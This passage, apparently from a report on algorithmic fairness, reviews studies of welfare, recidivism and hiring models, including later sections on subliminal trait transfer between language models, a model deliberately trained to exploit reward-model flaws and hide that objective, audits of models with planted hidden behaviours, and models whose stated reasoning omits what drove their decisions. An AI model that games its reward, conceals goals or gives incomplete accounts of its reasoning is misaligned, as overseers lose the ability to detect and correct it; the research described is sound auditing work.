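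But the people wrongly flagged in the pilot faced real investigations. The safeguard also covered only the groups the city had chosen to count, so it missed the effect on parents. Weerts (2026) argues in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Dutch human rights institute, that measurements and technical corrections are never enough to detect and prevent discrimination, because much depends on how an organisation uses a model and whether people can challenge the result. Weerts adds in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that discrimination can only really be established once it has happened. If so, a pilot can limit how many people are harmed but can't guarantee that nobody will be.

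After stopping the model, Amsterdam went back to caseworkers who, by the city's own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, said going back to them was also a decision to accept a biased process. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than caseworkers, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed it several times.

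## Can control of the training data control the model?

Amsterdam adjusted its training data so that Western and non-Western applicants got almost equal results in testing, but the pilot then produced a different bias. Even a well-chosen change to the training data can fail if the developer's other decisions undo it.

### What better data can change

Many AI researchers believe that biased data explain biased models. In 2020, a tool for sharpening blurry photographs turned a recognisable picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that "ML systems are biased when data is biased" and that the same system trained on photographs from Senegal would make everyone look African. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, disputes biased data as a general explanation but accepts that data can be a source of bias. Face-analysis systems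 were far worse at identifying the gender of Black women than of white men, and researchers attributed this to a lack of Black and female faces in the training data. According to Prospect's *how to make better algorithms*, such models do better on darker faces when developers train them on better data.

An experiment with Catalan prison records measured the effect of new data. Since 2009, prisons in Catalonia have used RisCanvi, a tool that predicts from 43 facts about an inmate whether he or she will reoffend and return to prison within five years of release. Staff and judges consider its predictions in parole decisions. Labelling the training data takes legal work, because returning to prison for a crime committed before the first sentence doesn't count as reoffending. As a result, RisCanvi often lacked up-to-date examples.

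In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) wrote a program that applied the legal rules to label about 17,500 releases, 17 times as many as RisCanvi learned from. They trained new models on about 10,000 of these and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. CatBoost combines decision trees, and SLIM adds up whole-number points for each fact. The last row of the table shows the results of pooling 78 SLIM-type models and giving each inmate the lowest score from any of them.

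| Model | Reoffenders missed | Others wrongly flagged | Correct overall | Largest gap in false positive rates between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi, as used | 84.3% | 5.2% | 71.5% | 7.5 points |
| CatBoost, new data | 12.1% | 46.6% | 63.6% | 11.4 points |
| SLIM, new data | 17.0% | 43.0% | 64.6% | 2.5 points |
| Lowest of 78 scores, new data | 31.1% | 27.8% | 71.2% | 0.5 points |

About 545 people in the test reoffended. RisCanvi missed about 460 of them, and SLIM missed about 93. But SLIM also flagged about 570 people who did not reoffend, compared with about 70 for RisCanvi, and was less accurate overall.

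The improvement can't all be attributed to the new data, because the type of model changed too. Singh and Castillo also trained SLIM to give equal weight to the error rates for reoffenders and for everyone else. When most people don't reoffend, that objective pushes a model to flag more people, which might have reduced the number of missed reoffenders even with the old data. A smaller comparison better isolates the effect of the data. Leaving out the 1,958 people in the training set who were released between 2015 and 2018 and had already reoffended consistently made the models less accurate, though the paper gives no figures.

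Control of the training data has a clearer effect through the labels, because whoever writes the labelling rule decides what the model predicts. RisCanvi learns from returns to prison, while ProPublica tested COMPAS against new arrests, which may partly reflect biased policing.

This is one reason why data appeal to regulators. A rule that only new crimes count as reoffending would apply equally to RisCanvi, SLIM and any tools that replace them. An inspector can also check training data before anyone builds a model. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) argues that rules based on a model's size or the computing power used to train it leave out the data it learns from. It also argues that data are a more durable basis for regulation, because trends in measures of model capability are hard to predict, and points out that existing laws on sensitive data could apply.

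### Different models from the same data

The three new entries in the Catalan table share their training data but make very different mistakes. Even models with the same accuracy can make different mistakes, which is called model multiplicity, and this matters for the claim that controlling the training data controls the model.

Suppose two lending models each make a wrong prediction about 100 of the same 1,000 applicants. If they are wrong about the same 100 people, they agree about everyone, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are the same answer. If they have no mistakes in common, they disagree about 200 people. When they share *s* mistakes, the number of disagreements is

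**(100 − *s*) + (100 − *s*) = 200 − 2*s***

With 60 shared mistakes, the models disagree about 80 applicants. Both are 90 percent accurate, so accuracy gives the bank no reason to prefer one, but the bank's choice determines which answer those 80 people get.

Singh and Castillo measured how often this happens in practice. Their 78 models were about equally accurate on the training data and had similar error gaps between groups. Two models picked at random agreed about a random person in the test 91 percent of the time. All 78 agreed about nearly 70 percent of people. Most of the remaining people had scores close to the cut-off.

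The models could have agreed much less often. If *r* out of *K* models are wrong about a person, *r* × (*K* − *r*) pairs of models disagree about that person, so disagreement is greatest when the mistakes are spread evenly across people. If 78 models were each wrong 35 percent of the time, about the error rate of SLIM, two random models might agree only 54 percent of the time. The Catalan models agreed more often because they tended to be wrong about the same people. Singh and Castillo suggest that their requirements narrowed the choice of models, since every model had to keep error gaps small and could never lower a score because of an unfavourable fact. Earlier studies without such requirements often found more disagreement, including on the COMPAS data.

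This suggests that controlling the training data can control a model's predictions fairly well. It gives less control over the reasons for those predictions, because the 78 models gave very different numbers of points for the same facts. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) mentions a more extreme case of two credit models with identical predictions, one influenced by gender and the other by income and tax history.

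The choice among the 78 models also had large effects. Compared with an ordinary SLIM model, using each person's lowest score wrongly flagged about 200 fewer people but missed almost 80 more reoffenders. Singh and Castillo defend this policy on the principle that doubt should favour the defendant. A prison service that cared more about missed reoffenders could use the highest score instead, without changing the training data.

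Some of the disagreement between models comes from their data. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) trained sets of 253 decision trees to predict whether Americans were employed, varying the settings and random starting points. Trees trained on the same 7,000 people disagreed about fewer cases than trees each trained on a new sample of 7,000. Changing the training data therefore changed some predictions that varying only the settings and starting points did not.

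In the college admissions experiment by Lee and colleagues, one extra year of training data made two models' scores for the same applicant differ by an average of 1.5 points on a ten-point scale. The models look less consistent than they would with yes-or-no predictions, because the scale also counts small differences. The extra data changed thousands of scores, but nobody chose which applicants' scores would rise.

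Randomness in training can also change a prediction even when the data stay fixed. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that two models trained on the same dataset can disagree. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) warns that a random seed, the number that starts a computer's random choices, can determine a patient's result.

A reviewer could benefit from knowing which cases comparable models disagree about. Frohnapfel and colleagues propose a "conflict ratio", the share of those models that disagree with the majority about a person. If 100 of 250 models would approve an applicant and 150 would decline, the ratio is 0.4, and the reviewer has good reason to rely on other evidence. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier work that found disagreement is greater near the cut-off and disproportionately affects people from minority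 groups.

### Design choices that shift the errors

Hooker (2021), in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*, objected to the belief that a model merely reflects bias in its data. Hooker argued that developers' design choices, such as how long to train a model and whether to use a technique that protects privacy, also affect who is harmed, and that changing these choices can be easier than collecting comprehensive data. As *Bias in the Machine?* summarises the argument, fixing the data requires knowing in advance which characteristics matter and having complete, reliable labels for them, and developers rarely have both.

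Compression is another such choice. Developers shrink models to run them on phones and other small devices. Pruning removes most of a model's weights, and quantization stores each weight less precisely. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained models to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities and compared ordinary models with models pruned of 95 percent of their weights. The pruned models' figures below, except for accuracy, were calculated by applying the paper's relative increases to the ordinary models' rates.

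| | Ordinary | Pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all faces | 94.7% | 93.4% |
| Wrongly labelled blond, male | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Wrongly labelled blond, not male | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| Wrongly labelled blond, young | 2.6% | 2.7% |
| Wrongly labelled blond, not young | 3.2% | 4.3% |
| Blond hair missed, male | 62.7% | 67.9% |
| Blond hair missed, not male | 19.1% | 26.8% |

Compressing the model lowered its accuracy by just 1.3 points, but raised false positives by about 50 percent for men and 6 percent for everyone else. Hooker and colleagues conclude that compression amplifies bias, and they connect the uneven rise to the training data, where blond men made up only 0.85 percent of the images.

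The age results support that conclusion, since the gap between younger and older faces grew from 0.6 to 1.6 points. The results for men are less clear. Their false positive rate was still much lower than everyone else's after pruning, and the gap in points narrowed slightly. The rate of missed blond hair rose by more points among people who weren't men. The experiment shows that pruning can hurt some groups more than others while barely changing overall accuracy, but whether it made the model less fair to men depends on the measure.

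The privacy experiment isolates the training method more sharply. Differential privacy limits how much a finished model can reveal about any one record in its training data. Ordinary training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to reduce its mistakes. The private version does this in three steps:

1. It calculates the adjustment that each example calls for.
2. It shrinks any adjustment larger than a fixed limit.
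3. It adds random noise to the combined result.

Limiting the size of each example's adjustment and adding noise affect rare examples most. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) trained models to read handwritten digits but kept only 500 of the 5,851 images of 8. Early in training, the average adjustment for an 8 had a size of 12, compared with less than 3 for common digits. A limit of 1 would cut an adjustment of 12 to a twelfth of its size, but an adjustment of 3 only to a third. A typical batch of 256 images also contained only two or three 8s, so there were few adjustments for 8s to outweigh the noise.

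With ordinary training, the model classified 97 percent of 8s and 99 percent of 2s correctly. With private training on the same images, it classified 98 percent of 2s correctly but only 77 percent of 8s. Shrinking the adjustments without adding noise gave 93 percent for 8s, so most of the loss came from combining shrinking with noise.

More images of 8s would probably have helped. But *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) reviews later studies that found unequal losses even when the groups were balanced. A group with more examples than the others can still lose more if its examples are harder to learn.

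Demelius and colleagues also tested a suggestion from 2023 that the problem mostly disappears when developers tune the settings specifically for private training. Across six datasets, tuning didn't reliably remove the unequal effect, although it could improve the balance between accuracy and fairness. The effect varied with the data and the measure. On one income dataset, private training widened the accuracy gap between men and women but not the gap in how well the model ranked them.

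Later tests of compression have also given mixed results. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites a study of 50 quantized language models in which up to 21 percent of answers switched between biased and unbiased. Switches in opposite directions can cancel out, so the average bias score may stay stable even when many answers change. *Fair-GPTQ* (2025) reanalyses an earlier study and reports that some measured biases rose after quantization, including a 14.2-point increase in biased answers about Sikhs. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) reviews the evidence and calls the overall effect an open question. In one set of speech models, training a smaller model to copy a larger one increased gender bias and reduced age bias.

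Hooker's general point has held up better than any rule about which techniques are harmful. Even if an organisation gives a vendor perfectly documented data, the error rates for a group may change if the vendor later compresses the model.

### What remains after removing a trait

Deleting a protected attribute leaves its proxies in the data. Stinson calculated from the 2000 US census that 6.8 percent of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75 percent of white people. In a group with 1,000 of each, about 68 Asian and 8 white people would have such surnames. Guessing that everyone with such a surname was Asian would be right about 90 percent of the time, though the first letter would be little help in classifying the rest of the group.

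Several weak proxies can combine into a strong one. Suppose a lender deletes ethnicity but keeps three facts about each applicant, each twice as common in group B as in group A. If the groups are the same size and the facts are unrelated within each group, an applicant with all three is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as likely to belong to B as to A, a probability of 89 percent. An inspector who checked one column at a time would find only a two-to-one difference in each and might approve all three.

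A model will use these facts if group B defaulted more often on the old loans, perhaps because earlier lenders charged its members more. Deleting all three might solve that problem, but one of them could be income, which also helps predict whether an individual can repay.

Some proxies are invisible to people. *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* describes a study in which models identified patients' race from chest X-rays with high accuracy, although their developers had neither programmed nor expected this ability. The information the models used is in the image itself, so developers cannot remove it by deleting a column from the data.

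Stinson also gives an example in which the data were accurate and the harm came from the rule that used them. In 2020, Toronto-area school boards assigned children to online classes in alphabetical order and then ran short of teachers. Pupils with surnames beginning with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for lessons.

Removing a trait can also have unwanted effects. Lee and colleagues report that, in earlier work at the same university, removing race from models that ranked applicants made the top-ranked group less diverse without making it meaningfully stronger academically. It also made most applicants' results more arbitrary.

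### A preference passed on through numbers

A proxy at least has some connection with the trait that a person could discover. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that language models can pass on a trait through data that seem to have nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

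1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists, which means training a finished model further. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

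The student sometimes became much more likely to answer "cat". An inspector could read every list and find no mention of an animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in OpenAI models and in Qwen, a model with public weights.

Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile and depends on LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves the original table of weights *W*₀ unchanged and learns a small addition:

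***W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*)*BA***

*B* is a tall, narrow table and *A* is a short, wide one. The rank *r* is the number of columns in *B* and rows in *A*, and α sets the strength of the addition. For a square table with 4,000 rows, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million weights, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000.

The experiments covered several animals and ranks, using 10,000 number lists for each student model. The table shows how often Qwen mentioned wolves, which was 8.9 percent of the time before fine-tuning. The system prompt, a short instruction placed before the conversation, told the model its name and that it was a helpful assistant.

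| System prompt in training, then in testing | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, then Qwen | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen, then none | 11.4% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.7% |
| ChatGPT, then ChatGPT | 61.0% | 97.9% | 95.7% | 17.9% |

The preference was strongest at middle LoRA ranks and mostly disappeared when the prompt changed between training and testing. Switching off LoRA's additions at the word "Qwen" in the prompt removed most of the effect. The preference disappeared with full fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues therefore consider subliminal learning an unreliable way to transmit behaviour.

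Later experiments suggest that the title of their paper is too strong. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found no transfer at any of eight learning rates under full fine-tuning with AdamW, a common procedure for updating weights. With a simpler procedure, the preference did transfer, though more weakly than with LoRA. The paper also cites two other 2026 studies that found transfer under full fine-tuning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that the best learning rate depends on the rank, so its experiments tune the two together. If a comparison used the same learning rate for every rank, a rank could appear to block transfer only because the learning rate was wrong for it.

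Filtering the data can work if the person doing it knows what to remove. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traced a teacher model's preference for cats to a single direction in its internal activity. Students trained on data from a model pushed in that direction mentioned cats about 20 times as often as the original model, and removing the direction from the training data prevented the effect. This required access to the model's internal activity, and the researchers already knew which trait they were looking for.

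Methods that trace a student's behaviour back to particular training examples are less dependable. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) found that most of these methods correctly identified the most influential pieces of text, but that training on the pieces they rated least influential sometimes passed on as much of the preference as training on a random selection.

These experiments involve language models learning from text that another model wrote. They don't show that a credit model trained on old loans can pick up a hidden preference this way. For such language models, a dataset that looks clean is weak evidence that the trained model has no hidden preference, and the same dataset can have a strong effect or none depending on how someone trains the model.

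### Control of case data

Control of case data works differently from control of training data. If a bank leaves postcodes off its application form, the model can't use them directly. Wrong case data can also change a score, as the false zeros did in Allegheny County.

But the person entering the facts doesn't decide how much they count. Suppose the applicant who scored 44 applied for another credit card two months ago. One lender's model subtracts 2 points for this, and another lender's subtracts 8. If the bank stopped asking about recent applications and nothing else changed, she would score 46 with the first model and 52 with the second, and only the second would approve her. A real model might also treat a blank as a bad sign, so leaving out a damaging fact could lower her score.

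The Catalan models show the same thing with real data. Prison staff record facts that can change during a sentence, such as an inmate's level of education. They are supposed to update these every six months but often take longer, so an out-of-date record can hide an inmate's progress. Singh and Castillo's rules guarantee that recorded progress never raises the score. How much it lowers the score, if at all, depends on the model, because the points for these facts varied widely across the 78 models and the rules let a model give a fact no points.

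Frohnapfel and colleagues note that, under the AI Act, organisations using a high-risk system should supply relevant and sufficiently representative input data. A bank could fully meet this expectation and still need black-box access to find out how its vendor's model uses an applicant's income.

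## Language models that screen job applicants

The bank's model returned a score of 44 without a reason. A language model that screens job applicants can add a paragraph explaining its recommendation, for example that an applicant has long experience but little knowledge of modern software. This explanation appears to show the recruiter the system's logic, and the recruiter can check part of the explanation. If the applicant has no degree according to the paragraph but the CV lists one, the recruiter has grounds to override the recommendation.

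The model's explanation of its decision is also an output, generated word by word, and it may not mention what decided the outcome. The same is true of a chain of thought, the working that many models write out before they answer. This text can affect the answer, because the model reads it when generating the answer, but other factors can influence the answer without appearing in the text. An auditor can test for them by changing one detail of the input, then checking whether the answer changes and whether the stated reasons mention that detail.

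### The same CV under different names

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, ran this test on hiring. They added names and pronouns suggesting a Black or white man or woman to 120 real CVs from IT workers, then had the models decide whether to interview each applicant. They left out nine very long CVs in most tests. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, such as a reminder that discrimination is illegal.

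With a short prompt, the models treated the groups almost equally. Karvonen and Marks then made the task more realistic by naming Meta as the employer and adding job locations and text about company culture from Meta's careers page. The table shows the gaps in interview rates in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. A positive number means that Black applicants or women had the higher interview rate.

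| Model | Race, short prompt | Race, with Meta's text | Gender, short prompt | Gender, with Meta's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 | 8.9 | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.3 | 6.8 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

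Every gap that appeared with Meta's text favoured Black applicants or women. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity passages on Meta's page caused the gaps, but deleting them left gaps of similar size. Text from the software company Palantir produced gaps in the same direction.

A gap in percentage points can understate the effect on applicants when an employer interviews few people. Another test used a prompt requesting only the top 10 percent of candidates. Under one of the four instructions, GPT-4o recommended 28 of 222 CVs with Black names and 14 of the same 222 with white names. The gap was only 6.3 percentage points, but GPT-4o recommended the CVs twice as often when they had Black names.

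Removing names would not have solved the problem. When Karvonen and Marks replaced names with membership of a college's alumni network, two models favoured members from historically Black colleges by an average of 7.6 points. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on anonymised CVs set in Singapore and found that the languages an applicant listed were enough to infer ethnicity, while hobbies and activities gave clues to gender.

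Pairing the CVs makes small gaps much easier to detect. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 pairs, and the model accepts 70 applicants only under the Black name and 30 only under the white name. The gap is (70 − 30)/1,000, or 4 percentage points. If names made no difference, the 100 changed decisions would split about evenly, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard error of √100 = 10. The actual difference is 40, or four standard errors. If the auditor instead compared 1,000 Black applicants with 1,000 different white applicants, and the model accepted about half of each group, the same 4-point gap would be only 1.8 standard errors and could easily be chance.

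The direction of these gaps may not hold for other jobs. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that language models favour women in many studies, but that the wording of the job advert may change this. A study of 98 occupations, described in Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), found that the average gender gap was near zero, but that women were at a disadvantage in some male-dominated occupations and at an advantage in some female-dominated ones.

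### Reasons that leave out the name

Karvonen and Marks also searched the models' written reasons for references to race or gender, using keywords and a second reading by GPT-4o. They examined three commercial models in conditions where interview rates differed significantly between groups, and found no reference to either. They then looked at the longer reasoning of Claude Sonnet 4 for 63 CVs where changing the name and pronouns had reversed the decision, and none of it acknowledged race or gender.

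One of these CVs describes an electrical engineer with about 20 years of mostly military IT experience. When the CV carried the name Tamika Williams, the model recommended an interview. Its explanation was that the applicant's experience, education and leadership outweighed two drawbacks, the government background and the CV's format. When the name was Todd Baker, the model rejected the applicant. It listed much the same strengths and drawbacks, but its explanation was that the drawbacks kept him out of the top tier.

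A recruiter who saw only Todd Baker's file could check every fact in the explanation and find nothing wrong. Plausible reasons may also make a biased recommendation harder to reject. Participants in the University of Washington experiment mostly followed biased advice even though it came without such detailed reasons.

Asking a model for its reasons can also change its decisions. Karvonen and Marks report that the racial gap in the commercial models disappeared when the models had to write a sentence or two before answering, although in their data GPT-4o still favoured Black applicants by an average of 3.8 points. The gap returned when the prompt also asked for the top 10 percent. Tan and colleagues found that asking for explanations may increase bias, so an employer can't rely on this to correct it.

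In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for influences on a model's decisions that its stated reasons leave out. Their program uses a language model to read a sample of applications and propose details that might affect the decisions, such as religion or formal writing style. It then creates versions of each application with and without the detail and compares the decisions. It reports a hidden influence if the detail has a statistically significant effect but appears in the stated reasons in no more than 30 percent of the cases where the decision changed.

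The program tested seven models on the same CV data and found unstated effects of about 3 to 5 points. Five of the seven models favoured women, and five favoured Black-sounding names. The program also found an effect in invented loan applications, where a sentence about belonging to a minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate by 3.7 points. Religion appeared in the stated reasons for only 12.4 percent of the decisions that changed.

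To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to secretly favour or penalise certain details. The program detected 85 percent of these planted biases. It can miss a bias if the first language model doesn't propose the right detail to test, or if the program mistakes related terms in ordinary financial reasoning for an acknowledgement of the bias. But it needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so an employer could use it on a vendor's system.

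Grok 4.1 Fast referred to demographics far more often than the other models. For one detail related to race, it mentioned the topic in its reasons in 67.5 percent of ordinary responses, compared with 6 percent for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, it often described an applicant's background as irrelevant. A reviewer can question such a statement, but calling race irrelevant doesn't show that it had no effect.

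### Testing stated reasoning with hints

Chen and colleagues (2025) also tested models' stated reasoning, using multiple-choice questions with known answers. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a suggestion that the user favours a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that acknowledged it, so the detail in an explanation isn't a sign that it is complete.

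Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, including several released in late 2025 and early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 answers. Hints influenced 10,276 of these answers. When a hint influenced an answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged it between 39.7 percent of the time (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9 percent of the time (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). The rate also varied by type of hint, and was only 35.5 percent for hints that relied on consistency.

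These results are better than the earlier ones, but the exact percentages depend on what researchers count as acknowledgement. Young reports that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

A recruiter who reads only a model's final explanation would miss many of the influences that its working mentions. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of these influences in about 87.5 percent of the models' working but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they recognise internally. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the working.

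The hint tests may still overstate how reliable a model's stated reasoning is in hiring, because a hint is a deliberate cue and a name is an ordinary part of a CV. Karvonen and Marks suggest that stated reasoning may be more reliable on hard problems that a model can't solve without working through them. A model screening a CV, however, can easily write plausible reasons for either decision.

### Neutralising race and gender inside the model

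Since instructions against bias had failed, Karvonen and Marks tried to change how the models process race and gender. As a language model reads, it represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, which it updates in every layer. Some combinations of these numbers tend to be higher when the text suggests one group and lower when it suggests another. Researchers call such a combination a direction. The method has four steps:

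1. Run the model on short invented scenarios about people from different groups, and average its internal numbers for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other to find the direction that separates the groups, after adjusting for how much each number usually varies.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction.
4. When the model reads a real CV, move its internal numbers to that midpoint, at every word and in every layer.

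Suppose the model used only two numbers, and that a CV gave (8, 9) with a Black name and (2, 1) with a white name. The difference is (6, 8), which has a length of 10, so the direction is (0.6, 0.8). To find a CV's position along it, multiply each number by the matching part of the direction and add the results. The first version's position is 8 × 0.6 + 9 × 0.8 = 12 and the second's is 2, so the midpoint is 7. The edit follows the formula

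***v*′ = *v* − (position of *v* − midpoint) × direction**

The first version becomes (8, 9) − 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 5). The second becomes (2, 1) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8), which is also (5, 5). The rest of the model now receives the same numbers for both names. Real models use thousands of numbers, and names affect them in more than one direction, so the edit makes the two versions more alike but not identical.

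Karvonen and Marks could edit only the four models whose weights were public. The table shows the results with Meta's text. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects, to check that the edit hadn't damaged the models' general abilities.

| Model | Race gap after edit | Gender gap after edit | Applicants accepted, before and after | MMLU score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
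| Mistral Small 24B | −0.6 | 2.4 | 39.7%, 32.9% | 79.9%, 79.8% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 0.2 | 0.7 | 53.5%, 67.0% | 73.2%, 69.5% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 1.1 | 83.1%, 86.7% | 77.3%, 76.2% |
| Gemma-2 27B | −0.5 | −0.5 | 79.6%, 79.3% | 75.7%, 75.2% |

The edit reduced the large racial gaps to almost nothing. It also reduced the gaps based on college membership, even though the researchers had derived the direction from invented scenarios rather than CVs. This suggests that the models use related internal signals for race in quite different texts.

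Some individual gaps are larger than the averages. With the edit, Gemma-3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points under one anti-bias instruction and men by 3.2 points under another. These opposite gaps partly cancel out in the average of 0.7.

The evidence that the edit preserved the models' performance is also mixed. MMLU scores barely changed for two models, but Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7 points. With the short prompt, no model's acceptance rate changed by more than 1.8 points, but with Meta's text the changes were much larger. Karvonen and Marks attribute these larger changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain them. Before the edit, Gemma-3 12B accepted 58.6 percent of Black applicants, the group it favoured. Afterwards it accepted 67 percent of all applicants, so the edit also made it more lenient.

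An employer would need to know whether the edited model still picked good candidates. MMLU doesn't measure this, and the CVs came without information about who would have done the job well.

### Searching for a hidden objective

Editing a direction works only if someone already suspects that race or gender is affecting the decisions. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could discover a problem without knowing in advance what it was. The researchers trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, by giving answers that those systems wrongly rated highly. They also trained it to conceal this objective.

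Anthropic describes the exercise as a game in which four human teams investigated the model. Three teams had its weights and training data, so they could query it, examine its internal activity and search the texts it had learned from. All three found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find it.

Access to the training data seems to have made the biggest difference. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, says that success relied heavily on samples of those data. But the exercise can't separate the value of the data from that of the weights, because the fourth team had neither. One team's failure also doesn't show that black-box access always fails.

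The result may not carry over to hiring. The researchers had planted the objective, partly through texts that described the behaviour, so a search of the data could find the explanation. A hiring model's preference for certain names could come from millions of ordinary texts, none of which mentions recruitment.

Black-box methods did better in a later comparison. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests, and let an AI agent investigate them with different tools. The agent could chat with every model but had no access to the training data. With chat alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of attempts. The best black-box tool, which used a second language model to generate many varied prompts, raised this to 58 percent.

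Tools that read or changed internal activity helped mainly with the models that were easiest to audit, raising the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with stronger training against confessing, the agent was slightly less successful with these tools than with chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes followed misleading clues from a tool or failed to see what a useful clue meant.

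Internal tools have done better in other tests. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity matched or beat the best black-box methods on two of three tasks that involved finding hidden information. Access to one hidden layer also greatly improved lie detection in the experiment by Goyal and colleagues. Asking the model about itself is a weaker method. *Did you lie?* (2026) questioned a model with a known hidden objective and found its answers unreliable.

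### Why internal evidence is hard to interpret

A model can also contain information about race that it doesn't ordinarily use. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested Gemma-3 12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved 27.3 percent of applicants with white names and 27.1 percent of those with Black names. The 22 pairs that received different decisions split almost evenly, 12 to 10.

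Inside the model, however, the difference between Black and white applicants grew through most of the layers. The researchers took 32 white applicants the model had approved and shifted its internal activity in the direction associated with Black names. With a large enough shift, the model refused almost all of them. Shifting the activity the other way for refused Black applicants had little effect.

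Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that testing outputs isn't enough. This is a reasonable warning about new conditions, but it doesn't show that the mortgage decisions were unfair. The strongest interventions were 40 times the average difference between the groups, so they show what the model could do under artificial conditions, not how it treats ordinary applicants. The hiring results are better evidence that a change in conditions matters, because a page of ordinary company text was enough to produce a 10-point gap in the same model.

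The two studies also show that the effect of an internal signal is hard to predict. In hiring, Gemma-3 12B favoured Black applicants, while in the mortgage test a push towards Black names led to refusals. Tripathy and Buckmann found the opposite asymmetry in Qwen2.5. In Llama-3.1, pushing did not reliably change decisions. An auditor therefore can't assume that a finding about one model applies to another.

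*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) found that, within a model, a race direction learned on one task significantly reduced bias on another in seven of eight combinations. The size of the reduction varied, and the method that reduced bias most also lost some accuracy.

Researchers can find a direction in a model's internal activity without knowing what it represents. Tripathy and Buckmann used a sparse autoencoder, a tool meant to break that activity into recognisable features, and found none related to race. They suggest that the information may be spread across many features, or that their version of the tool was too small to isolate it. An auditor who relied on this tool alone might have concluded that the model had no representation of race.

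Changing a model's output doesn't necessarily remove the information about gender. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested edits meant to switch the gender in an older model, Llama-2-7B. Three simpler edits changed which gendered words the model was more likely to produce, but a separate classifier could still recover the original gender in 89 to 99 percent of cases. A stronger edit reduced this to 63 percent. It also made the person's profession, which a CV-screening system needs, harder to recover, with accuracy falling from 56.2 to 49.5 percent.

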